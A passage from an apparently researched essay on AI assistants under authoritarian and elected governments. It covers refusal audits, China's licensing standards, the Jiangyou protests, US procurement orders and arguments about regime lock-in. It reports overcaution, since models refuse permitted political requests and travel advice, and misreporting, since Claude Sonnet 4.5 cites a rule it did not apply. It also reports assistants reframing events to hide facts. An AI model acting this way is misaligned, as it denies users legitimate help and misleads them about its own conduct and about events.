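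The refusals closely fit the theory of revolt. Across all settings, the Chinese models refused 54 per cent of requests to organise people in support of the government, but only 42 per cent of requests to express an opinion against it. A government that fears coordination more than criticism would want this, since people who can organise a rally in its favour can also organise one against it. The models were also more cautious about organising non-political activities, but only by 8 percentage points, compared with 27 for political requests.

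Even so, a calculating ruler might want the models to refuse fewer than 42 per cent of critical requests, because complaints also reveal which officials are failing. The models can distinguish criticism from organising. When Liu and colleagues gave the critical requests to three of the Chinese models, the models classified 95 per cent as involving no mobilisation. The models may refuse so many requests because companies face punishment for allowing too much but not for blocking too much, though the researchers could not test this. They also caution that their experiment shows how the models treat China but not whether Chinese regulation is the cause.

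The form of refusal depended on the language. In Chinese, 23 per cent of answers to political requests were deflections, such as sending the user to official channels without openly refusing, compared with 2 per cent in English. An English-language audit that counted refusals would therefore miss much of what Chinese users experience.

### Assistants built in freer countries

American models also refused more often when a request concerned China. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) found a similar pattern for other countries. The Board is an independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions. In March 2026 it asked ten models from six companies, five of them American, to write protest flyers and satirical limericks about leaders and governments. It sent all the requests in English from Australia, where criticising any of these governments is legal.

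On average the models refused 34 per cent of requests about Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey, which punish criticism of the authorities. They refused 14 per cent of requests about Chile, Japan, Taiwan, Britain and the United States. Refusal rates differed greatly between models.

| Model | Refused, restrictive countries | Refused, freer countries |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 59% | 16% |
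| DeepSeek-V3 | 35% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 30% | 1% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 30% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 24% | 23% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote all five flyers requested against Donald Trump and all five against King Charles, but none against Xi Jinping, the Saudi crown prince or the king of Thailand. When it refused to write one against Turkey's president, it cited a rule that "applies to any political figure, regardless of country", but it did not apply this rule to Trump. The Oversight Board warns that a model's account of its own behaviour is unreliable, and that a confident but false account can mislead users further.

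These refusals do not seem to come from approval of the governments. The models were as willing to give opinions about restrictive governments as about freer ones, and when they did, they were less likely to recommend supporting the restrictive ones. But they were more likely to advise against protesting, usually because of the danger. In Kuran's theory, this combination of a low opinion and reluctance to act on it can keep a regime in power.

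The Oversight Board could not determine the cause of the refusals, which might be training text, post-training, deliberate restrictions or a mixture. Fear of breaking local law does not fully explain them, because Taiwan protects free speech, yet requests about it had the fifth-highest refusal rate of the ten places. This looks more like a general avoidance of subjects that are sensitive in China. The findings are also limited because the Board used a small set of requests and tested the underlying models, not the apps that most people use.

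Developers have explained little. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate* that Meta declined to comment on these findings and that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did not respond. Anthropic says it trains Claude to be politically even-handed. That may explain why Claude often declines to give political opinions, but it can't explain why Claude would write flyers against Trump and not against Xi. For Chinese developers, the nearest thing to an explanation is a report by China's internet regulator on a 2025 campaign, which Pan and Xu quote. The report credits BaiChuan with dropping questionable data sources and the company 360 with blocking politically sensitive content more accurately.

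### What users can notice

These audits measure the assistants' answers but not whether the answers changed anyone's beliefs. People may distrust a slanted answer or already know the facts. Pan and Xu suggest that well-informed users often ask sensitive questions just to test the system, so censored answers do them little harm, but do more harm to people who want the information. The closest evidence on beliefs is the American pilot with one-sided answers about social media, and nobody knows whether slanted answers about a user's own government would have a similar effect.

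The effect probably depends on whether users realise that something is wrong. An open refusal is easy to notice, and an answer that vanishes halfway through is even easier. Users who recognise censorship can turn to another assistant, as some did in Shanghai. But people can notice a refusal without recognising it as censorship. DeepSeek refused to give Pan and Xu travel advice about one section of the Great Wall, possibly because an inscription praising Mao is nearby. A tourist would probably have assumed the refusal was a technical fault.

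Silence, in which an assistant answers but leaves something out, is much harder to notice, even for auditors. In the study of images, about 85 per cent of responses omitted or misstated at least one fact the researchers expected, and the non-Chinese models did no better than the Chinese ones. Most of these gaps were harmless. When an answer omits a massacre, neither a user nor an auditor can easily tell whether it was censored or just brief.

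Confident reframing hides missing information by putting other content in its place. In that study, a search for typical refusal phrases caught 73 per cent of refusals but fewer than 5 per cent of reframed answers. Users get a fluent reply to their question and have no obvious reason to look further. The experiment with the supposedly Chinese chatbot suggests that knowing where an assistant comes from may not help them much.

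Unlike silence, reframing makes claims that other sources can contradict. Someone who has read that a "vocational training centre" was a detention camp can tell that the assistant's answer is false, and may then doubt its other answers. Overt praise also makes slant easier to spot, and the share of slanted answers containing it rose from 47 to 75 per cent over the four Qwen generations. Reframing should therefore work best on people who have no other source, while silence may be safer for a government whose citizens can compare several assistants.

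## How governments respond to assistants

China had national rules for AI assistants within nine months of ChatGPT's release in November 2022, long before researchers had measured how much a conversation with one can change people's political views. It has since added detailed tests and separate rules for AI companions. Some other governments have built their own assistants or made deals with foreign companies. In the United States, officials have used public money and threats of legal action to influence what assistants say. These actions are good evidence of what governments want from assistants, but much weaker evidence that any government has lost its legitimacy because of them.

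### Licensing in China

China's Interim Measures for generative AI took effect in August 2023. They require AI services to uphold the state's "Socialist Core Values" and to train on data from lawful sources. Global Voices, a site that covers online censorship, takes the second requirement to exclude anything the authorities have banned. An earlier draft would have made every provider apply for a security assessment before opening to the public, but the final version requires this only for services "with public opinion attributes or social mobilization capabilities" (Library of Congress, 2023).

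Those two categories correspond closely to the two dangers in formal theories of revolt: people think worse of the government, and they find out who agrees with them. The government fitted assistants into a system it had built for social media. As Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) explain in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (*Journal of Democracy*), China has used the same wording since March 2022, before ChatGPT was released, to decide which platforms must report how their recommendation systems work.

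A company must file a new model with China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, before offering it to the public. The China Media Project, a research group, describes the process as laborious and concerned mainly with whether the model is likely to violate the Communist Party's values. But the process does not keep many companies out. *China TMT*, a newsletter from the law firm Bird & Bird, counts 73 newly filed services in one announcement from late 2025.

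The Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), a national standard in force since November 2025, describes the tests. Its list of 31 risks begins with inciting people to subvert state power and includes harming the national image, discrimination and copyright infringement. An appendix suggests what a company should prepare.

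| Material for the tests | Minimum size | Updated at least |
|---|---|---|
| Keywords that signal forbidden content | 10,000 | Weekly |
| Questions to check that answers are safe | 2,000 | Monthly |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | Monthly |
| Questions the model should not refuse | 500 | Monthly |

The last row matters most for what users see. The questions a model should answer include ones about China's system, beliefs, image, history and heroic martyrs, so a company cannot pass by refusing everything political. Its model has to discuss China's system without harming the national image. That gives companies a reason to replace refusals with the official account, as newer versions of Alibaba's Qwen seem to have done. The timing fits this explanation, because the standard grew out of a February 2024 technical document, but the Qwen models also changed in other ways.

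The standard also helps explain why Chinese services rely so heavily on filters. It requires at least 90 per cent of a model's sampled answers to be free of all 31 risks before any filtering. A model can therefore meet the standard even if one answer in ten contains something forbidden, and the company has to filter those answers out. The limit for training data is tighter. A company may not use a website at all if more than 5 per cent of a sample from it is illegal or "unhealthy", which would presumably rule out a foreign newspaper that often criticises the party.

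Providers must also warn users that they can be suspended for repeatedly entering forbidden content, and must suspend those who do. A model that runs on a phone or laptop must check its output against a list of keywords and keep a log, and the list must update whenever the device goes online. This part of the standard is aimed at official products, so someone who downloads an open model and runs it with other software can avoid the list.

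The standard may be less strict in practice than on paper. Its translators at Georgetown University doubt that China can enforce the harder requirements while its AI companies compete so fiercely and release new models so quickly. Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and DeepSeek also helped draft the standard.

### The Jiangyou protests

In August 2025, residents of Jiangyou, a city in Sichuan province, protested against what they considered a weak official response to a case of teenage bullying that someone had filmed and posted online. Police beat protesters with truncheons and hauled them away. Videos of the protests soon disappeared from social media, and by 5 August the microblogging site Weibo was blocking searches about them.

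The China Media Project then questioned the leading Chinese assistants on their companies' own websites. Some questions used the Chinese word for soy sauce, which sounds like "Jiangyou" and which people were using online to evade censors.

| Assistant | Asked about | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5 | "Jiangyou police" | It refused at once |
| Kimi-K2 | "Jiangyou police" | It refused at once, but gave some information about the "soy sauce" bullying |
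| DeepSeek | "Jiangyou police" | It began an answer about the protests, which then vanished; it also refused the "soy sauce" question |
| Ernie-4.5 | "Jiangyou police beat people" | A ready-made text called the claim inaccurate; it gave some information about the "soy sauce" bullying |
| Doubao | The bullying | It gave information and suggested changing the subject |

Ernie's text appeared all at once instead of word by word, so someone at Baidu had probably written it for the occasion. According to the text, the claim must be wrong because the police "maintain social order and protect people's lives and property", and people should not spread unverified information. A user who had not seen the videos might have believed it. DeepSeek's answer, which vanished, probably did the government more harm than good, since it confirmed that there had been protests and that somebody wanted to hide them.

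The companies' assistants also differed on older events. DeepSeek and GLM refused to discuss the 2023 trial of two human rights journalists, while Ernie and Doubao described it in detail. Kimi gave a full account of a driver who had rammed a crowd outside a primary school, drawing on articles that had since disappeared from WeChat. Because the assistants should have agreed more if the regulator had dictated every answer, it seems more likely that the regulator specifies the result and each company works out how to achieve it.

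These were only a few questions, and the same assistant may answer differently on another day. Nobody knows how many people asked about Jiangyou, or whether a fuller answer would have led any of them to join the protests. But the case shows that control of assistants can keep up with the news. Once someone has downloaded a model, the company that made it can't change that copy to block questions about a new protest, but the copy also contains no information about the protest. A hosted assistant can search for the latest reports, and its company can block a new keyword the same day.

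### New rules in 2026

In April 2026 five Chinese government departments issued rules for AI services that imitate a human personality and offer continuing emotional contact, such as virtual friends and partners. The rules took effect on 15 July. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) lists the forbidden content, which includes incitement to subvert the state and "historical nihilism", the Communist Party's term for accounts of the past that discredit it. The rules also forbid companies to manipulate users' emotions or make users dependent, and ban virtual partners for minors.

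China's rules on AI companions leave ordinary assistants largely unaffected, because they exclude services for work, education and answering questions. Many of the new duties would make sense in a democracy worried about lonely teenagers, but the rules also make companions' political content subject to the state's approval. This matters because a companion that people talk to every day would be a promising tool for stealth persuasion. A provider must report to the regulator before launch and again on reaching a million registered users or 100,000 monthly ones. Fines for most serious violations are small, at up to 100,000 yuan (about $15,000), so the power to suspend a service is the greater threat. Large developers had begun switching off AI characters a week before the deadline, according to Rossiyskaya Gazeta's *China tightens control over AI* (2026).

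The companion rules restrict companies more than they restrict the state, so a Chinese user who complains to an assistant about a corrupt official has some protection from advertisers but very little from the police. Providers may not share conversations without the user's consent unless the law provides for it, and they must keep network logs. Existing rules already require some AI services to verify users' identities.

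China has also continued its campaigns against particular kinds of content. People's Daily's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026) reports that one campaign had removed 5.61 million items and acted against 49,000 accounts by September. Its stated targets were false information, impersonation, violent or vulgar material and harm to minors. Readers cannot tell from the total how many items were political, and "false information" could cover both a made-up report of an earthquake and a true report of a protest.

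### Foreign assistants and other dictatorships

The political scientist Eddie Yang (2024) writes in *Authoritarianism Could Poison AI* that China banned ChatGPT for fear that it would let people get around the country's internet controls. According to the journalist Ian Williams, regulators also reportedly told Chinese technology companies not to offer it to their users. OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT in China either, so the government had less work to do. The government acted before most people depended on the product, and so avoided the kind of reaction that followed its sudden block on Instagram.

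Foreign companies that operate in China face a different kind of pressure. Global Voices repeats a single user's claim, passed on by a dissident, that Microsoft's Copilot would not explain how to remove Xi Jinping from power but would explain how to remove Donald Trump. American models also refuse more requests about China when the user is in Australia, so Copilot's refusal may have had nothing to do with Chinese law.

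Russia has put more effort into domestic assistants. State-controlled Sberbank launched GigaChat in 2023. In a speech that November, Vladimir Putin complained that Western systems ignore or "cancel" Russian culture. OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT in Russia, so the government has had less need for a Chinese-style ban. The United Arab Emirates has welcomed foreign companies while building its own models. A government research institute in Abu Dhabi trains the Falcon family of open models, and in May 2025 OpenAI announced a partnership with the country that included a large data centre and nationwide access to ChatGPT.

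The alternatives to a ban also have weaknesses. A national model is expensive and has no political effect if people prefer a foreign one. A partnership gives citizens a good assistant immediately, but the foreign company still controls the assistant's answers. The government gains some leverage because the company now has a data centre and a market to lose. Outsiders cannot easily observe this leverage, and its existence does not show that the Emirates have used it to change any answers.

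### Pressure from elected governments

In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that allows federal agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles (Federal Register, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, 2025). The models must be "truth-seeking", which means they give accurate answers and admit uncertainty, and "ideologically neutral", which means they do not slant their answers toward "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). If an agency cancels a contract because the company broke its terms, the company pays the cost of removing the model.

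The order does not regulate how models work in the private market, and it states that the government should hesitate to do so. But at the signing, Trump said, "I encourage all American companies to join us in rejecting poisonous Marxism", as quoted in Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025).

DEI was the order's only example of a dogma, and critics concluded that neutrality meant agreement with the president. The Brennan Center's *How Trump's AI Policy Could Compromise the Technology* (2025) argued that companies would have to conform to the administration's ideology, which would result in censorship. But the guidance that followed in December is milder. In *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), the budget director, Russell Vought, repeated the neutrality principle without mentioning DEI. He mostly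 asked for documents, such as a company's rules of use and a summary of how it trained the model, and for a way for users to report biased answers. The guidance does not bind national security systems and expires after two years unless the budget office renews it.

Agencies can ask for more information when they think they need it, including the system prompt, the filters and any changes a company made to satisfy a foreign government. Information about those changes could also be useful outside the US government, because nobody outside the companies knows why American models are so cautious about China.

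Enforcement has been light. Hickok (2026), in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, objects that companies evaluate their own models and that user complaints usually go to the company instead of the government. Agencies need to change existing contracts only where practicable. Grok remained in wide federal use in March 2026, although civil society groups, including Hickok's own, had complained that it was far from neutral and had produced conspiracy theories. Hickok suspects that the administration accepts some kinds of bias. The public cannot see the versions of assistants that agencies use, so it cannot check whether the order has changed any answers. Agencies have continued to carry out the order, and the Energy Department made the guidance part of its own purchasing in May 2026 with *Acquisition Letter No. AL-2026-05* (2026).

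In July 2025 Andrew Bailey, then the attorney general of Missouri, wrote to Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI to object to how their assistants responded when asked to rank the last five presidents "from best to worst, specifically regarding antisemitism". According to the Missouri Attorney General's Office, ChatGPT, Meta AI and Gemini put Donald Trump last. Bailey called such answers propaganda and suggested that they might break Missouri's consumer protection law. Platformer's *The campaign to make it illegal for ChatGPT to criticize Trump* points out that Republicans in Congress were meanwhile accusing technology companies of censoring too much.

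Bailey's letters come closer to censorship than the federal order does. They concerned answers given to the whole public, and in them Bailey threatened companies with legal action over a ranking of presidents, which is an opinion and cannot be true or false in the way a date can. A consumer protection case over such an opinion would probably fail in an American court, but a company may find it cheaper to stop its assistant from ranking presidents than to win the case.

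American officials still have much less power over assistants than Chinese ones. Chinese law bars a company from serving the public until it satisfies the regulator, whereas an American company that fails to satisfy a federal agency loses that agency's business. MLex, a legal news service, explains that the American government may not ban kinds of speech but may send a message through its spending. How far it may go is disputed. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein, quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Evaluating the 'Woke AI' Executive Order* (2025), asks whether the order is a proper use of the government's purchasing power or a violation of the First Amendment. Companies can ask a court to decide that question, newspapers can publish the letters, and users who dislike one assistant's politics can switch to another.

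The American order is about race and sex, and the letters were about one president's record, so neither case was about belief in the system of government. But an attorney general could write the same kind of letter about an assistant's answer on whether officials counted an election honestly. The official would then be pressing a company to change what people believe about who has the right to govern.

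### Whether AI strengthens dictators

The best-known evidence that AI and dictatorship help each other comes from facial recognition. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), the economist Martin Beraja and colleagues compared records of unrest in China with local governments' purchases. After unrest, local governments bought more facial-recognition AI, and these purchases reduced later unrest. The contracts also helped the winning companies develop more new products, for private customers as well as the state, and made them more likely to export.

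Language models could extend this to speech. A report by the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, summarised by the Human Rights Foundation, found that China uses them to automate censorship, improve surveillance and suppress dissent before it spreads. Global Voices describes a leaked dataset of 133,000 items that seems to be for training a model to sort online content into 38 categories and pick out sensitive material. Nobody has established who made it. If such systems work, a government needs fewer human censors, who are slow and may sympathise with the people they silence.

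Eddie Yang doubts that AI will censor dissent as well as rulers hope. A model learns to recognise dissent from examples, but in a repressive country censors have deleted many of them and frightened people have never written others. Yang tested this with an experiment and data on Chinese censorship, and Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* reprints his summary of the results. AI was less accurate at censorship where there had already been more censorship and repression. Its accuracy fell further in a crisis, when people say what they had been hiding, and adding more data did not easily solve the problem.

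Yang admits that a Chinese censor can get around this by training a model on what people in free countries openly write about Chinese politics. That should help with old subjects such as Tiananmen Square. It would help less in the first hours of a protest in Jiangyou, when nobody abroad has heard of it and local people are using "soy sauce" as a code word for it.

Anastasopoulos and Lian make a related argument about mistakes. A system that looks for dangerous people needs a threshold for who counts as dangerous. Setting it low catches many innocent people, who then resent the government, but raising it means missing real opponents. They call this the autocrat's calibration dilemma, and it is worst when opponents are rare. In their example, one person in every 10,000 is a real threat, which would mean 100 people in a city of a million.

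| Accuracy of the system | Threats flagged (of 100) | Innocent people flagged | Share of those flagged who are threats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 99 | 9,999 | 1% |
| 99.9% | 100 | 1,000 | 9% |
| 99.99% | 100 | 100 | 50% |

At 99 per cent accuracy, the police would have to investigate about 10,000 people to find 99. The lower rows of the table suggest that a more accurate system could make the task manageable. With a hundredth as many errors, the police would have about 200 people to investigate, which they could do in a week. Anastasopoulos and Lian believe that no amount of computing power can change this arithmetic, but their other points are more persuasive. Opponents change their habits once they know what the system looks for, and local officials adjust the data to please their superiors, so real systems may never get near the accuracy in the last row.

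The dilemma also limits assistants less than it limits the police. An innocent person whom the police detain will remember it for years, and so will the family. Someone whose innocent question is refused will mostly be annoyed. A government can therefore tolerate far more mistakes when it filters answers than when it makes arrests. It cannot ignore them altogether, and China's two sets of 500 questions are an attempt to make models block enough without blocking too much.

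Yang's trade-off applies more strongly to a ruler who hopes to learn from what people tell an assistant, because people who fear that the police can read their complaints will take them elsewhere, as the graduate student in Shanghai did.

### Control, concessions and force

If assistants did reduce a regime's legitimacy, the government could tighten its control of information, address citizens' complaints or rely more on force. Governments have recently done all three, but none of these cases clearly began with an assistant.

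Tighter control is the best-documented government response. A China Media Project researcher quoted by Global Voices said that in early 2025 DeepSeek's R1 model would discuss China's territorial disputes in the South China Sea in some detail. The version released that May gave less detail and defended China's position more firmly. Semafor's *China using AI for censorship and surveillance* (2025) reports that, after a Politburo meeting about the internet late that year, analysts warned that Chinese AI regulation was turning increasingly to censorship and surveillance.

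None of this shows that belief in the Chinese system had fallen. The reporting rules for platforms date from before ChatGPT, and the rules for assistants came before many Chinese people had used one. This timing fits the theory of informational autocracy, which predicts that a government will act against a threat it expects before the threat appears. DeepSeek may also have drawn more official attention simply because it had become famous.

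The clearest case of concessions is the end of China's "zero covid" policy. For almost three years, officials had enforced lockdowns with the help of a phone app that coded each person green, yellow or red. In 2022 officials in Henan province reportedly turned bank depositors' codes red to stop them travelling to a protest about their frozen savings. Protests against the lockdowns broke out in several cities that November, with people holding up blank sheets of paper, and on 7 December the government lifted many restrictions. It also detained some protesters and suppressed discussion of the protests. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this pattern of tightening and sudden loosening "threshold whiplash".

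Assistants cannot have caused China's move away from lockdowns, since OpenAI had released ChatGPT only a week earlier and did not offer it there. The government was responding to visible protest, along with the economic strain of the lockdowns. Doubts that people share only with an assistant do not put pressure on a government unless it reads the conversations and chooses to act on them.

Iran is the most extreme example of a government using force. After the protests of 2022, it installed AI cameras to identify women who broke the dress code, but many kept defying it. In January 2026 millions of people in all 31 provinces joined the largest protests since 1979. Anastasopoulos and Lian write that the regime survived through extreme violence, including live ammunition and foreign militias, and that the number of dead may exceed 30,000. By then the government had stopped relying on persuasion,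 and controlling an assistant's answers would have made little difference. Police also used force in Jiangyou, but the unrest there began with anger about a bullying case, and assistants were involved only afterwards, in the attempt to hide what had happened.

To show that assistants caused any of these reactions, researchers would need to compare places where the use of assistants differs for reasons unrelated to politics. Guriev and colleagues could make that kind of comparison between regions because mobile internet spread slowly. Assistants, however, reach every province on the same day through the same apps, and their first users are richer and better educated than other people. Governments also add controls where they expect trouble, so if a city with strict controls later has more unrest, the controls may have failed or the government may have correctly expected unrest there.

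The effect of regulation on answers should be easier to measure than its effect on regimes. Chinese companies file new services every month, and some also publish models that anyone can download. Researchers could save a model when it first appears, ask it and the filed service the same questions, and repeat the test each week as the keywords change. The next time protests like those in Jiangyou break out, they could see which company changed its answers first and how many hours after the first protest.

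## Whether state-controlled assistants could make a regime permanent

Governments can already change what assistants say about a protest within days. Some writers on the long-term future worry that AI could do much more for rulers by producing lock-in, where a regime or a set of values becomes extremely hard to change for a very long time. The argument that assistants could produce lock-in has five premises.

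1. Reliance: most people get what they know about politics from assistants.
2. Control: the state dictates the political answers of every assistant they can reach.
3. Influence: those answers largely decide whether people believe in the regime's right to rule.
4. Inheritance: children and later AI models learn from a world that the earlier answers have shaped.
5. No exit: the usual causes of a regime's fall, such as revolt, splits in the elite, succession, economic failure and foreign defeat, no longer work.

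The premises come from several writers, most of whom had much more powerful machines in mind than an assistant.

### Where the argument comes from

The economist Bryan Caplan, writing for Econlib (2005), asked whether the totalitarian regimes of the 20th century were short-lived by nature or by luck. He concluded that their main weakness was succession. Stalin's successors killed far fewer people, and Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese resume fairly normal lives after Mao. Caplan thinks that contact with freer countries demoralises potential successors, but that a state that cuts off this contact falls behind its rivals. He therefore most feared moves toward a world government, which would have no rivals, and technology that solves the succession problem.

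Caplan gives a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next thousand years and last at least a thousand years. *Stable totalitarianism*, an overview by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, puts the risk of stable totalitarianism over roughly the next century below 1 per cent. Both numbers are guesses, and neither is about AI assistants.

*AGI and Lock-in*, by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, explains how artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do almost any intellectual work people can, might solve the succession problem. As the philosopher William MacAskill summarises the argument in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), a dominant power could write a constitution, train an AGI to enforce it and put the police and military robots under the AGI's command. It would store copies of the AGI in several places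 in case someone destroyed one. As later AI systems learned and changed, it would reload the original to check that they still followed the constitution. A single country could do the same within its borders, but the result would last only if the country could hold off the others.

MacAskill adds that rulers need not achieve all this at once. If they can secure their power for 10 years, they may use that time to secure it for another 20, and then another 40. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Suppose each stage has a 90 per cent chance of success. Five stages would last 310 years, and the chance of completing them all would be 0.9⁵, or 59 per cent. With a 10 per cent risk of collapse every decade instead, the regime would have only a 4 per cent chance of lasting that long. The argument therefore depends on each stage lasting about twice as long as the one before. According to 80,000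 Hours, no past regime has kept an oppressive system unchanged for more than about a century.

### Beliefs and power

An AGI that commands the police would lock in a regime's power, because citizens would be unable to change the constitution even if they hated it. A state-controlled assistant would at most lock in beliefs, and the government would depend on people continuing to hold them. Kuran's theory of hidden discontent shows how a regime can keep power even when citizens don't believe in it. Beliefs can also persist for centuries without a government to enforce them.

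In *The totalitarian threat*, Caplan argues that totalitarian governments needed only a small fraction of their brutality to stay in power, and used the rest to try to turn ordinary, self-interested people into willing servants. If an assistant could change people this way, a regime could last with much less violence.

MacAskill expects that the subjects of a dictatorship after AGI would probably endorse the regime, because the rulers would have designed them to. Most of these subjects would be AI systems, and the rulers might also choose the preferences of human children. The rulers would then not need surveillance. But this argument depends on the power to design minds, and an assistant that answers questions about pensions has nothing like that power.

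### How one model's output trains the next

AI models learn from public text, including a lot of text written by earlier models. Roberts, a political scientist who studies Chinese censorship, discusses this loop in an interview with Truex in *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships?*. She expects government-paid posts on Chinese social media to matter partly because later models will learn from them. She also says Russia has put websites online so that they enter the public web archives that developers use for training text.

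Suppose 20 per cent of what people write about an event gives the government's version, and models write half of the new text about it. If the models repeat that version as often as it appears in their training text, its share stays at 20 per cent, so copying alone does not spread it. But if the state makes every assistant give that version every time, its share of new text rises to 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 20, or 60 per cent. If models write nine tenths of the text, it rises to 92 per cent.

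The loop also slows recovery. Suppose a new government ends the control, and later models go back to copying their training text. If models write half the text, the share falls from 60 per cent to 40, then 30, then 25 over three generations of models. If they write nine tenths, it takes about seven generations to halve the excess. Developers could speed up the recovery by training on older text, unless the old government had deleted it.

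This calculation assumes that assistants never influence what people themselves write. If people come to believe the assistants, the 20 per cent will rise too.

### A model of beliefs that reinforce themselves

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) models what happens when an AI system and its users learn from each other. They all try to estimate the same unknown quantity, such as last year's economic growth, and keep receiving unbiased but imprecise evidence. At each step, the AI combines the users' beliefs with its own evidence and tells everyone the result. Users treat this result as independent evidence, although it already includes what they told the AI. They therefore count their own evidence twice and report back with too much confidence, which the AI passes on to everyone.

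Suppose there are *N* − 1 users, the AI gives each user's belief a weight of λ₁, and each user gives the AI's belief a weight of λ₂. Each time a belief passes from the AI to the users and back, its weight is multiplied by (*N* − 1)λ₁λ₂. With 100 users and both weights at 0.05, this factor is 0.25, so repeated beliefs lose weight and everyone eventually learns the truth. With both weights at 0.2, the factor is 4, so old evidence counts 4 times after one round trip and 16 times after two. It soon overwhelms new evidence, which arrives at a steady rate. Whenever the factor is above 1, the group is certain to settle on a false value.

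We cannot apply this threshold directly to real assistants, because with a hundred million users, weights barely above 0.0001 would exceed it. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that people tend to give each person's opinion less weight as a group grows.

The model does not include a government, and adding one makes complete lock-in less likely. If a state dictates an assistant's answers, the assistant no longer learns from its users, so λ₁ is zero and there is no echo. Suppose growth was 2 per cent, but the assistant always reports 6 per cent, with as much confidence as users have in their own evidence. A user who gives the assistant a weight of 0.1 will settle on (2 + 0.1 × 6)/1.1, or about 2.4 per cent. A user who gives it a weight of 1 will settle on 4 per cent. The propaganda affects users' beliefs for as long as they trust the assistant, but their own evidence limits the effect. To produce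 an echo, state propaganda would have to reach later AI models through what users write.

Qiu and colleagues also simulated the process with 100 copies of a small OpenAI model. Each copy held an opinion on a topic such as whether population decline is good for young people. In every round, the copies consulted a supposed expert that was secretly summarising their own opinions. On all four topics, their opinions converged near one extreme. But the researchers had told the copies how far to trust the expert, and the copies never received new facts.

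The evidence from real users is mixed. Qiu and colleagues analysed about 838,000 conversations that 167,000 people had with ChatGPT models through another website over a year, and measured how varied the users' own messages were on morality, politics and religion. Over time, variety fell among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5. On their main measure, the trend turned downward each of the three times the site switched to a newer version of a model. When they followed the most active 1 per cent of users and adjusted for other influences, the estimated effect of updates on variety was negative on all six measures but statistically significant on only two.

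Qiu and colleagues call this evidence preliminary and do not know why the drops occurred. People's questions can also become more similar without people coming to agree on the answers. The study did not measure belief in any government, and no government was trying to steer the users.

### Control of every assistant

Most people do not yet get their news from assistants, according to the Reuters Institute's surveys. This could change if assistants replace search engines and people lose the habit of looking things up. Kim, Lee and colleagues warn in *Position* that heavy reliance on AI erodes the skills people need to manage without it.

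A government can control information more easily when it comes from only a few sources. Roberts compares today's assistants to television before cable, when a handful of channels supplied most of the information. China can block ChatGPT and regulate the domestic companies, and most people will use the assistants that are still available.

The main gap in this control is that many Chinese companies publish their models for anyone to download. Pan, who studied Chinese models' refusals with Xu, points out in the same interview that users can retrain these models to remove political restrictions. Roberts adds that AI could do some of the work of the civic groups that China has suppressed. A few people could use it to search government documents for signs of corruption without forming an organisation.

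However, few people are likely to retrain a model for political reasons, since most of the Beijing students did not even use free access to foreign news. The government could also order companies to stop publishing their models. These gaps probably do not threaten a government from one year to the next, but a permanent regime would have to keep them small for centuries. The people who use them are also likely to be those who care most about politics.

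Most dictatorships could not achieve even this much control, because they depend on AI from other countries. Pan notes that a government using Chinese models for surveillance would lose them if China decided to keep the technology for itself, and that American companies could also cut off access. Similarly, a regime that relied on a foreign company's assistant for its legitimacy would give that company, or its home government, a way to undermine the regime.

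### Whether people would keep believing

Even if a state controlled all of an assistant's answers, people would not necessarily believe them. In an unpublished study, Truex concluded that Chinese readers of the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, know it favours the government and can allow for the bias. Pan adds that even perfectly rational people learn less when they cannot tell which sources have been captured. If they are right, an assistant that everyone knows the state controls would make people ignorant or cynical rather than loyal.

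State-controlled assistants may earn more trust than a party newspaper because they are useful for other things, and their slant can be hard to notice. Even people who believe nothing an assistant tells them may remain obedient, because they cannot learn from it how many others want the government gone. Distrust is therefore a stronger reason to doubt that a regime could fix people's beliefs permanently than to doubt that it could stay in power permanently.

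People may also avoid an honest assistant by choice. In one scenario that people concerned about AI risk have debated, a pastor asks an AI system how AI will affect the congregation. The system predicts that members will keep their faith if they use AI to defend it and lose it otherwise. It recommends content filters, monitoring and special lessons for children. Some families follow the advice, and in the year 3000 their community still teaches that the Earth is less than ten thousand years old.

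Sceptics doubt that anyone could sell an assistant that kept its owner away from every other assistant for life. Sooner or later, most people would talk to an honest one out of curiosity or by chance. If that assistant cared about their welfare, it could patiently help them out of a bad situation.

A family cannot easily tell an honest assistant from a manipulative one. If the internet fills with AI systems built to exploit people, parents will have good reason to let a trusted assistant screen all their children's conversations with other systems. That assistant could block honest systems along with dishonest ones. Some people would also buy assistants that confirm what they already believe.

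The sceptics assume that people are free to try another assistant, but a dictatorship can ban the alternatives and present the ban as protection from fraud and foreign manipulation. Some citizens would welcome that, probably including several of the Shanghai users who preferred Chinese assistants.

But a country is harder to seal off than a congregation. Unhappy members can leave a congregation, so those who remain tend to be believers. A dictatorship keeps its doubters if it closes its borders, but opening them lets its citizens see how other people live.

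### When a ruler dies

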